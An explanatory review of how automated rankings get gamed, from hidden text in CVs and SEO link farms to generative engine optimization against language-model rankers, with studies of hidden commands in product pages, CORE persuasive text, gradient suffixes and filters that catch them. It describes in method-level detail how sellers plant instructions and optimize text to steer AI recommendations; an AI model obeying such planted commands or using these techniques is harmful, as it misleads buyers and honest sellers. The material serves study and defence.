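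A supervised test or work sample measures the ability itself, or something much closer to it than a letter does. Practising for a good test can also make people better at the job. The burden falls mainly on applicants. If 40 people each spend three hours on an exercise for one vacancy, the 39 who don't get the job have done 117 hours of unpaid work. An employer can cut this to 12 hours by testing only five people, but then it has to choose those five from their CVs. Supervision makes it harder to get help from a chatbot, but it may require travel or time off work, which is hardest for carers and people who already have jobs.

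Identity checks address the narrower problem of one person taking the test and another turning up for work. They don't measure ability, and they require honest applicants, most of whom will be rejected, to give the company personal documents.

Some recruiters reject applications that contain hidden text. Natalie Park of the e-commerce company Commercetools told HRreview that she does, and that she sees such text almost every week. Software that did this automatically would sometimes reject people who had done nothing wrong. The false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' manual checks included decorative text in a CV template and watermark remnants left by file conversion. Software meant to detect AI writing is riskier still, because it makes many mistakes and, according to Dartmouth's advice, is biased against non-native English speakers.

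### Whether applicants are acting reasonably

In MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), a recruiter does not blame applicants even for hiding text in their résumés, arguing that employers have built systems that reward talking to machines over doing the job. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist at ResumeBuilder.com, told The Independent that frustrated people will try anything to get an interview, especially after submitting more than 100 applications.

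Applicants have good reasons for some of this behaviour. They can't see the rule they are judged by, usually get no explanation and can't appeal to a person, because no person saw the CV. If a change of wording can reverse more than a quarter of a model's choices, applicants who ignore wording leave part of the result to chance. Employers also use AI to save effort, so they can't easily object when applicants do the same.

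The case for adding a hidden command to an application is weaker when it harms other applicants. A shortlist has a fixed number of spots, and an applicant who uses a hidden command to rise six places in the ranking pushes six others down. Each applicant may have a reason to add one, but if they all do, nobody gains and the employer has worse applications to read.

Honesty matters more than whether the applicant had the software in mind. If an electrician has done both kinds of work, changing "installation of public lighting networks" to "street lighting maintenance" helps the employer find a suitable person. Using hidden text to list a certificate the electrician never earned is a lie, however bad the screening is. Using it to list a real one is less serious, but the applicant still gets credit for something the interviewer can't see and so won't think to ask about.

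## Web search rankings

Web search has a longer record of commercial pressure than any other automated ranking system. Site owners were already hiding keywords in web pages in the 1990s, much as some job applicants now do in CVs. A high ranking brings visitors and sales, and Fortune valued the business of helping sites rank higher at $76 billion in 2023.

Early search engines mostly compared the words of a search with the words on each page, so a page that mentioned "cheap flights" ten times could outrank one that mentioned it twice. Site owners responded by repeating popular phrases, often in text that visitors couldn't see. This was easy because they controlled all the words on their pages. Google, founded in 1998, also used links from other people's pages, which site owners controlled less. Repeating words then helped a site less, so owners turned to getting more links.

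### PageRank and link farms

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, counted links as votes and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. Their formula, PageRank, gives page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d) + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q).

The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so each page's score is split among the pages it links to. The constant d is usually 0.85, so a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Since every score depends on other scores, the search engine starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

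Suppose three bloggers each link to a good shoe shop and to nothing else. Nobody links to the blogs, so each scores 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. The good shop scores 0.15 + 3 × 0.1275 = 0.53, while a bad shop without links scores 0.15. The bad shop's owner then puts up ten pages that link only to the shop. Its score rises to 0.15 + 10 × 0.1275 = 1.43, well above the good shop's. If the shop links back to the ten pages, part of its score flows out to them and returns, which raises its score to 5.14. SEO specialists call such a group of pages a link farm.

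Link farms exploit the 0.15 that every page gets even if nothing links to it. In 2004, researchers from Stanford and Yahoo proposed a fix called TrustRank, which gives a starting score only to pages that people have checked. The ten new pages would then score 0 and add nothing to the pages they link to. But the fix makes links from reputable pages more valuable. Under the original formula, a newspaper page with a score of 40 and 20 links already adds 0.85 × 40/20 = 1.7 to each page it links to, more than ten empty pages can. The newspaper can sell such a link, and the formula gives it the same weight as an unpaid one.

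### Bought links and J.C. Penney

The best-known case involved J.C. Penney, an American department store. In February 2011, David Segal reported in The New York Times that for months Penney had come first in Google's results for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An SEO expert working with the newspaper found links to Penney's site on more than 2,000 pages, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Penney denied authorizing the links and dismissed its search consultants.

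Google manually lowered Penney's rankings after the newspaper alerted it. Across 59 searches that the newspaper tracked, Penney's average position fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. The penalty came after Penney had already held its top positions through the Christmas shopping season.

In April 2012, Google released Penguin, an update that automatically lowered the rankings of sites with suspicious links. This let firms game the results in a new way, by pointing bad links at a competitor. Google then gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore suspicious links instead of lowering the whole site. The change protects innocent sites from links they didn't ask for, but a firm that buys links Google ignores loses only the money it spent on them and can try again.

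### Mass-produced pages and rented reputations

A site can also publish a separate page for every phrase people might search for. By 2010, companies known as content farms were paying writers a few dollars an article to do this. Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered the rankings of sites with many pages that had little content, and Google said it noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches. Publishers later found cheaper ways to produce such pages, including language models.

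Google's old rule covered automatically generated pages, but it had become hard to tell whether software alone had written a poor page. In March 2024, Google replaced it with a rule against producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people, software or both write them (Google, 2024). Google has to infer the publisher's purpose from the pages. The same announcement banned buying an expired web address to exploit the reputation of the site that used to be there. In Google's example, someone buys the address of an old medical site and fills it with low-quality casino pages.

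Renting space on an established site can be easier than buying one. Some news publishers let outside companies run coupon or review sections under the publishers' own web addresses, where the pages ranked better than they would have on an unknown site. The March 2024 rules prohibited this if the publisher had little involvement and the aim was to manipulate rankings. A publisher that helped produce its coupon section, for instance by getting the coupons directly from shops, could keep it in the results.

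That exception lasted eight months. Google's reviewers found licensing agreements, part-ownership and other complex arrangements that gave the publisher some role in the outside content. In November, Google announced in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that no amount of publisher involvement would excuse using a site's reputation this way. It also warned that moving a penalized section to another part of the same site might count as evasion. In January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025), coupon pages run by outside companies disappeared from the top of a German results page where many news sites had previously appeared.

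Publishers changed their pages and also complained to regulators. According to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026), they argued that sponsored sections and reviews with sales links are ordinary sources of income for a news organization. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025, after complaints from the German media company ActMeraki and others. The Commission said the policy appeared to hit a common and legitimate way of earning money, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google, which risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, called the investigation misguided.

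Google gave way on enforcement in the European Economic Area (EEA). Since 30 August 2026, its manual penalties under this policy have affected only searches made outside the EEA (*Update to the Site Reputation Policy*, 2026). Within the EEA, Google may instead rank the outside company's section separately from the rest of the site. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a coupon page that ranked well only because of its host may end up in much the same position under either method.

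Ranking a rented section separately from the rest of the site looks like the better fix where it works, because it removes the advantage the section gets from the site without anyone having to prove what the publisher intended. However, Google says only that this happens over time, so a rented section may keep earning money for a while.

None of these fixes has been final. Google lists spam updates in March, June and August 2026, and between March and August it also extended its spam rules to AI answers. Another update followed in September and took nearly 14 days to roll out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*).

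### A year of product-review searches

Google announces its updates but publishes little about how well they work. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, usually every two weeks, from August 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes them on.

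The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. A site with such links earns more from a high ranking than from careful testing. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a search engine for research that matches words and covers a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Results that looked like reviews | Most frequent sites classed as spam |
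|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |

*From Bevendorff and colleagues. The last column covers only the sites that appeared most often, which the researchers classified by hand.*

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most search results used affiliate marketing. Only 2.35% of pages in ChatNoir's whole collection had affiliate links, but most pages in the collection have nothing to do with shopping, so ChatNoir's 18% is a fairer comparison. Part of the gap between Google and that 18% arises because Google found more reviews, which the searches asked for. Scaling ChatNoir's figure up to Google's share of reviews gives about 25%, not far below Google's 29%. The same adjustment for Bing gives about 27%, far below its actual 42%.

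Few people use ChatNoir, so hardly anyone writes pages to rank well on it. Its low spam figure is therefore not evidence that a simple search engine resists gaming.

Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, Bevendorff and colleagues classed only one as an authentic review site with real product tests. Seven were review farms, which mass-produce shallow buyer's guides, and four were outright spam. Pages nearer the top of the commercial results also had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer, simpler and more repetitive. The researchers treat repetitive wording as a sign of low quality, but longer texts naturally repeat more words, so this evidence is weaker than the count of spam sites.

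Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links fell on the pages that had the most. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Some spam sites first looked like real review sites, then switched to copied Amazon listings. On Bing, the pages with the most affiliate links lost almost 70% of them between February and August 2023, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited from Google's updates.

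Google replied that the study covered only product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of search, and that the study itself had found Google improving and doing better than its competitors. Both points are fair. Searches for "best" products attract much more gaming than searches for a bus timetable, because a click can earn a commission. Even for product searches, more than half of Google's results were the kind of page the searcher wanted, and the worst spam rarely lasted. Search has stayed useful through decades of gaming, but only because search companies keep repairing it. The study can't show how quickly the results would get worse without those repairs, since the companies have never stopped making them.

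### Why the most relevant page shouldn't always come first

Search engines traditionally order pages by how likely each is to be relevant to the search, a rule called the *probability ranking principle*. This works well if the pages stay as they are. *A game theoretic analysis of the adversarial retrieval setting* (Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proves that when authors rewrite their pages to rank higher, the principle can serve readers worse than another rule would.

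Suppose that of every 100 people who search for "jaguar", 60 want the animal and 40 want the car. One publisher has a page about the animal, and another has an equally good page about the car. The search engine puts the animal page first because more people want it. Sixty people find what they need at the top, and the other 40 find it in second place.

The publisher of the car page wants to rank first, so it replaces that page with one about the animal. The two pages are now equally relevant, and each ranks first half the time. The publisher gains, but the 40 people who wanted the car find nothing about it.

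If the search engine tossed a coin for first place instead, the car publisher would come first half the time with either page and would have no reason to switch. All 100 people would find what they wanted, although an average of 50, rather than the original 40, would have to look at the second result. Ben-Basat and colleagues proved that adding chance to a ranking can make readers better off overall, much as Braverman and Garg found for decisions to accept or reject people. The example depends on both pages being good, because tossing a coin between a good page and a spam page would only reward the spammer.

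Strict ranking by relevance can also keep publishers rewriting their pages indefinitely. In the model in *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023), publishers want to rank first but also want to keep their pages close to the originals. Two publishers might repeatedly overtake each other with small edits that match the search slightly better, until one decides that first place is no longer worth the changes and restores its original page. The other can then move back toward its own original, and the race starts again. Madmon and colleagues showed that this instability harms readers in the long run. They proposed two families of ranking rules that depart from strict relevance order, and ways for the designer to balance readers' interests against publishers'.

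### Competitions between authors

Publishers don't know a search engine's formula, but they can see which pages rank highest. For *Information retrieval meets game theory* (2017), Raifer and colleagues ran the first controlled competitions to study how publishers use this information. Students edited short texts over several rounds, trying to get them ranked as high as possible for a given search. After each round, they saw the ranking and one another's texts. Many copied from the texts that had ranked highest.

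Copying the winner is a sensible response to uncertainty about the ranking formula. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes a score that rises as a text uses the searched word more often, up to an unknown peak, and then falls. Suppose three texts use the word 4, 9 and 20 times, and the one with 9 wins. The best number might be 7 or 12, and an author who guesses wrong could do badly. Raifer and colleagues proved that copying the winner limits how much worse an author can do, in the worst case, than if they knew the formula. If all authors copy the winner, none has a reason to do anything else.

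An author who copies useful facts may improve a page, so copying isn't always gaming, but it makes the results more alike. In later competitions run by Goren and colleagues, authors converged on the same content, which can leave readers with less relevant material to choose from.

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Groups of four or five models competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 searches with commercial intent. The models in each group were identical except for instructions to write as a student, an editor or some other character.

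The models' texts also grew more alike, and they were more similar than the students' texts. Students and Llama models differed less in exact copying. After seven rounds, groups of four students had an average of 3.8 different texts, while groups of four Llama models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. In groups of five Gemma models, only about half of the texts eventually remained distinct. The similarity is probably due in part to using the same model for every author, whereas publishers on the real web use a wider mix. But if most publishers came to rely on a few models, a search company might struggle to restore variety by changing its ranking formula, because the choice of model affected the outcome of these competitions more than the formula did.

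Human judges rated the models' winning texts as better written than the students', though slightly less relevant. Telling the models not to copy one another made their texts more distinct, but the winning texts tended to be less relevant and lower in quality. A search company that penalizes copying could therefore discourage authors from adopting the best page's strengths.

Language models may also be better than people at this kind of editing. *RLRF* (2025) reports that models working only from prompts consistently outperformed students when each had a single round to revise a text. It then trains models on the results of simulated competitions, so they learn directly from the rankings a formula produces.

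## Text written to rise in a language model's ranking

In those competitions, language models wrote texts for a conventional ranking formula. In AI search and online shopping, a language model often does the ranking too. If somebody asks a chatbot for the best travel kettle, a search engine finds perhaps ten listings, and the service puts their text and the question into one prompt. The model then writes its recommendations in order.

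A language model ranking kettles can't test them. It has only the text, most of which the sellers wrote, so a kettle with a persuasive description can rank above an identical kettle with a dull one. Matching the buyer's words also helps. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, planted the claim that an invented camera was the best one to buy. When the user asked for the best camera, the answer mentioned no other product 36% of the time. When the claim and the question matched less closely, this happened at most 9% of the time.

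A conventional formula mostly scores each page by itself, but a language model reads all ten listings together. Hu (2025) points out in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that one seller's text can therefore change how the model treats the other listings. For instance, a seller could describe a rival's kettle as unsafe.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording alone affects a product's ranking. The researchers published web pages for 80 invented brands, each selling six versions of one product with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version had a plain description and reviews generated from a template, and the other five had text rewritten by different GEO methods. The researchers gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. If wording made no difference,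 each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version rewritten by CORE, one of the GEO methods, came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

CORE adds an argument for the product to its listing, has a language model rank it against rival listings, and revises the argument until the product rises. Text that works on one model can fail on another. When the researchers gave the same descriptions and reviews directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it usually put the CORE version last and most often chose the plain original. Even among the three chatbots that favoured CORE overall, any two picked the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands.

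Several of CORE's developers worked on this test, and they had used some of ChatGPT's rankings to tune the CORE text, which may have raised its score on ChatGPT. The test also gave the chatbots the links. A real seller would first have to get a search engine to find the pages, for instance by posting on sites that AI search already cites.

### Why early studies disagree

The first large study of GEO made it look easy. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and compared the new answer with the old one. Their basic measure of a page's visibility was its share of the answer:

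share = words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer.

A page's share is 25% if the sentences that cite it contain 50 words of a 200-word answer. The main score also gives more weight to sentences near the start of the answer. An unedited page scored 19.3, about an equal share among five pages. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Repeating keywords from the question, the old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7. Quotations also raised the score on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, from 24.1 to 29.1.

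Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, got a very different result. They tested most of the same kinds of rewriting, plus two new ones, on more than 1,900 searches for retail products, books, video games, news and other information. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain, about a third of a place, came from putting a summary for the language model at the top of retail product descriptions. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked.

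Moving a product's unedited text to the top of the model's input had a much larger effect than rewriting it, raising retail products by an average of 2.8 places in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A seller gets that position by ranking well in the ordinary search that runs before the model answers, so Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model.

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CORE, found the same dependence on order in four larger models. Before any rewriting, the product that came last in the search results never reached the model's top five. The best kind of CORE text moved it to first place about 80% of the time. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect with GPT-4o-mini.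 CORE text put the last item first in 33% of cases when it imitated a chain of reasoning and in 56% when it imitated a customer review.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to differences in what the two studies measured. An answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier, and someone choosing from a list of products mostly cares about the order. This explains only part of the gap, because Aggarwal and colleagues' main score accounts for position and rose about as much as the plain word count. But a page also gains on that score when more sentences cite it, wherever they appear in the answer. The type of question may matter too, since a quotation gives a model something to copy when it explains the history of Swiss chocolate but is less useful when it helps someone choose a keyboard.

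### Fifteen methods under one test

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (Their benchmark is unrelated to a set of questions with the same name that Aggarwal and colleagues released.) They used 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and each of the 729 items took a turn as the one a seller wants to promote. A method could change only that item's description. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ranked each list in ten random orders before and after the change, so that no item benefited from a lucky position. The researchers took the item's median place each time and calculated

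normalized rank gain = (place before − place after) / (L − 1),

where L is the length of the list. An item that climbs from 7th to 4th in a list of ten gains (7 − 4)/(10 − 1) = 3/9, or 0.33. Climbing from last to first gives 1, and staying in the same place gives 0.

The most effective method was a search that used feedback from the ranker. A language model generated sentences to add to the description, and the search tested each one on the ranking model and built on the most successful. This gained 0.179 on average, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items to first place. It needed an average of 74 trial rankings per item. When the same language model wrote one persuasive addition without feedback, the gain was only 0.053.

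The best plain rewrite gained 0.125, or about 1.1 places, without feedback from the ranker. It combined several changes, such as a more confident tone and added quotations. The search with feedback did better on average, but its lead is not statistically reliable given the study's many comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini the two methods were about equal.

Gradient-based suffixes did worst, with gains of at most 0.031. To make one, software with full access to the model's weights calculates which changes to a short string of text would most improve the product's rank, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The result often looks like gibberish. The software fits the string to one particular prompt, but a real platform surrounds the listings with its own instructions. In this test, the suffixes had to work under an unfamiliar prompt, whereas the search with feedback could try its sentences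 on the real one. A seller who knew the platform's prompt might do much better with gradients.

Nimase and colleagues also showed how much a result can depend on the test. They scored a set of suffixes from StealthRank, one of the gradient methods, twice on the same ranking model. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 with the shared test. In one set of 30 products, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from almost four places to about a quarter of a place.

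StealthRank's script put the text into a format designed for an older model, Llama 2, and it listed the products and worded the question differently from the shared test. The shared test also took the median over ten shuffled orders. Nimase and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so they can't say which mattered most. But StealthRank had optimized the suffixes within its own set-up, so the suffixes probably suited that prompt better than any other. The lower figure is a better guide for a seller, who doesn't know the platform's prompt.

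Even under the shared test, gains varied a lot between models. The best plain rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. The lower figure is still a rise of about 0.7 places in a list of ten, several times what Puerto and colleagues found for the same kind of rewrite on GPT-4o-mini. One reason may be that the questions in GEO-BENCH are vaguer. If a buyer says only that they are looking for a book, the model has little basis for ranking the books except how appealing each description sounds.

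### When competitors do the same

A method that works for one seller may stop working once the others adopt it, as happened with hidden commands in CVs. Puerto and colleagues tested this by having one to ten sellers in the same list use the same rewriting method. The average gain per seller fell steadily as more sellers used the method and approached zero when all ten did.

The same change can help some pages and hurt others. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages, the page that ranked fifth on Google gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%. They present this as good news for small businesses, which tend to rank low, but readers benefit only if Google had ranked those pages too low.

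Hidden commands can leave all the sellers worse off. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four invented products, and varied how many of the product pages contained a hidden command telling the model to choose that page's product. A seller gained by adding a command no matter how many competitors had already done so. But as more sellers added them, the systems recommended all of the products less often than when no page had one. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several such commands. These systems date from early 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

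This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. In Hu's model, two sellers compete for a market worth 1. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. A seller who succeeds alone takes the whole market, and if neither succeeds they split it. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to β because buyers trust the answers less.

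Suppose p is 0.6, c is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A seller who manipulates alone then gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.75 on average. If both manipulate, each gets 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.36.

| | Seller B refrains | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A refrains** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.20, B 0.75 |
| **Seller A manipulates** | A 0.75, B 0.20 | A 0.36, B 0.36 |

*Average payoffs from Hu's formulas, with illustrative values.*

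If B refrains, A can get 0.75 instead of 0.50 by manipulating. If B manipulates, A can get 0.36 instead of 0.20 by doing the same. So both manipulate, and each earns 0.36 instead of the 0.50 they would have earned if both had refrained.

Sellers who compete month after month might hold back for fear of retaliation. Suppose each seller will manipulate forever once the other has done so. Manipulating first then brings an extra 0.25 this month and costs 0.14 in every later month. Hu shows that restraint is worthwhile if the sellers value a dollar next month at no less than

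(0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.36) = 0.64

of a dollar today. Most businesses value next month's income much more highly than that, so by this calculation restraint should be common. But the calculation assumes that each seller can see whether the other has manipulated. In practice, sellers mostly see the resulting answers, which also vary by chance, and a market may have hundreds of sellers instead of two.

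A weak defence can even make manipulation more likely. If manipulation always succeeded, a fight would leave each seller with only 0.20, and fear of that would restrain any seller who valued next month's dollar at 60 cents or more. A filter that cuts the success rate to 60% makes the fight less damaging and raises that threshold to 64 cents, so sellers who value the dollar at between 60 and 64 cents would start manipulating because of the filter. A strong filter avoids this problem, because manipulation in this example is unprofitable when it succeeds less than 10% of the time. In Hu's model, it always helps to make manipulation more expensive, for example by penalizing failed attempts as well as successful ones.

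### What filters catch and what they miss

A fair test of a filter has to count the honest listings it flags, because a filter that flagged every listing would catch every manipulator. Nimase and colleagues used a language model as their main filter, asking it whether a description contained anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They set it to flag 6% of the original descriptions, then measured how much of each method's gain remained. A second filter looked for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and also flagged about 6% of the originals.

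| Method | No filter | Model judge | Keyword filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback (Llama as writer) | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Search with feedback (Qwen as writer) | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Best plain rewrite | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
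| More confident tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Gradient suffix (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

*Normalized rank gain when each flagged text goes back to the original, from Nimase and colleagues. With both filters, a text counts as flagged if either one flags it, and about 10% of originals do too.*

The judge gave a randomly chosen text from the Qwen search a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original description 88% of the time. But many original descriptions also scored fairly high. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the judge caught only 22% of the texts from the Qwen search.

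The keyword filter did well against the best plain rewrite, because 74% of those rewrites contained a listed word. It would probably do worse against sellers who knew the list. A perplexity filter, which looks for text that is hard for a language model to predict, is useful only against the gradient suffixes, because the other methods in the table produced text more predictable than the original.

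Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many honest sellers. Suppose a shop has 1,000 listings and 50 of them contain text from the Qwen search. The judge would flag 11 of these and 57 honest ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The false alarm rate can also rise when a filter is used on a different shop. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold on four of their collections, aiming for 5% false alarms, but the judge flagged 43% of the original descriptions in the fifth.

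SCI-Defense, the filter that Yu and colleagues developed, uses a language model to score each listing on five kinds of persuasion: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader step by step to a verdict. One very strong score is usually enough for a flag, and the filter moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. In a test with 1,152 CORE texts, it caught 90% of those that imitated reasoning and 96% of those that imitated reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. At those rates, it would catch about 46 of 50 CORE texts in the example shop and wrongly flag 11 honest listings.

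A platform could instead have a language model rewrite every description in neutral language, or cut them all to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared these options with SCI-Defense on 240 CORE texts, 105 of which had pushed a product into the top three. SCI-Defense and shortening each stopped 104 of the 105, and rewriting stopped 98. The methods differed more in their effect on honest sellers. Rewriting pushed 4.0% of all the honest products in the test out of the top three, shortening pushed out 4.5%, and SCI-Defense pushed out 0.6%. SCI-Defense also records the reason for each flag, so a seller can appeal against something specific.

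These results depend on CORE text being long and argumentative. A filter that flagged long listings caught 80% to 87% of it with about as few false alarms. When Yu and colleagues shortened the CORE text to the length of an honest listing, it reached the top three less than half as often, but SCI-Defense stopped few of the cases that still did. SCI-Defense also caught only 2% to 3% of descriptions with a more confident tone or added statistics, and less than 1% of those that claimed the product was suitable for every imaginable use. GPT-4o-mini wrote, ranked and judged the manipulated texts, which may have made them easier to recognize.

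Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tried to catch this subtler kind of rewriting in AI search. Their system, GEO Defender, first picks five of ten candidate pages for the language model to read, using software the researchers trained to rank original pages above versions rewritten by GEO methods. It then gives the model written guidance on using sources, which another language model compiled from earlier successes and failures.

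Without a defence, answers used the rewritten page as a source 50.3% of the time, averaged over five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GEO Defender reduced this to 6.2%, a fixed warning about manipulated sources reduced it to 47.0%, and a perplexity filter reduced it to 50.0%. The warning worked better on GPT-5.5, but it also made that model use the other pages less. With GEO Defender, answers used the other pages slightly more than without a defence.

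That last result doesn't show how much GEO Defender harms honest sellers, because it covers only pages that nobody had rewritten. Li and colleagues note that the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. A page picked at random from the ten would have a 50% chance of reaching the model, so a rewritten page used in only 6.2% of answers has probably lost visibility it would have had without the rewrite. A site owner who innocently used the same rewriting method would presumably suffer the same loss.

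### Where helpful writing ends

All of these rewrites are gaming in the strict sense, though some still help the buyer. A kettle may rise in the ranking if the seller adds that it works on both American and European voltage, which will help a traveller choose, or if the seller calls it "the ultimate choice", which gives the traveller no information.

Martinez (2026) reviews 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and argues that wanting to be seen doesn't by itself make a change manipulative. Martinez proposes asking whether the text is true, whether it keeps the original meaning, whether the writer discloses what they have done, and whether it contains hidden instructions. Hidden commands clearly fail these tests, and so does much of the CORE text. In one example from Yu and colleagues' test, a supposed customer describes trying several engine hoses and seeing a named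 competitor's hose fail under pressure. No such trial took place, and inventing customer reviews may also break consumer-protection law.

Adding statistics is a less obvious case, because researchers often class it as a legitimate technique. It was among the most successful techniques in Aggarwal and colleagues' study. But a language model asked to add statistics may invent them. In one of that study's examples, the model added a 70% increase in the use of robots to an article without giving a source. Kong and colleagues used software to compare the numbers in rewritten product descriptions with the products' specifications. In all 80 descriptions rewritten to add statistics, the software flagged numbers that contradicted the specifications or had no basis in them. It flagged only 6 of the 320 descriptions rewritten with the other four methods.

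A platform that has the specifications can therefore catch many false numbers without guessing the seller's motives. It can't check a claim to be the best this way. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a shop may say it sells the best and cheapest smartphones because people search for those words, and that conventional SEO encourages sellers to match their customers' language. Penalizing such claims would penalize many ordinary businesses.

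Motive is an even less reliable test when the seller's text is accurate. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, a tool that learns what AI search systems prefer and rewrites pages to match. The researchers report that it makes pages more visible without making the answers less useful. Li and colleagues used AutoGEO as one of the seven attacks that GEO Defender is meant to stop. They define an attack by the writer's malicious intent, but their filter examines only the text, so it can't distinguish an honest shop that used AutoGEO from a dishonest one.

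## Posting on the sites that AI search tools cite

Persuasive text helps a seller only if an AI search service reads it. These services may never read a new shop's own website, so some sellers post on sites that the services already cite. Many of these sites host *user-generated content*, meaning pages the public can add to or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a quiet travel kettle. The service rewrites the question as one or more searches, such as "quiet travel kettle reviews". A search engine returns matching pages, and ranking software keeps those that look most relevant and credible. A language model then writes an answer from passages in those pages and cites some of them. A planted post can drop out at any step. The model may also cite the page without using the planted claim, or repeat the claim without citing the page.

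The seller can't control the searches or the ranking, but that matters less if the same few sites keep coming up. The company that runs a site decides who can post there, and the AI company decides which pages to cite. A forum moderator who approves a harmless-looking comment about a kettle doesn't know that a chatbot will present it as evidence.

### Real posts about invented things

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI search depends on a few sites. In March 2026, the researchers, most of them at Fudan University, put 120 questions to ten services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and several Chinese chatbots. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The top 20 sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot. Reddit was the most cited site on Google AI and Grok.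 Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, gave 25.9% of its citations to sites belonging to or closely tied to ByteDance, over 13 times their share on the other services.

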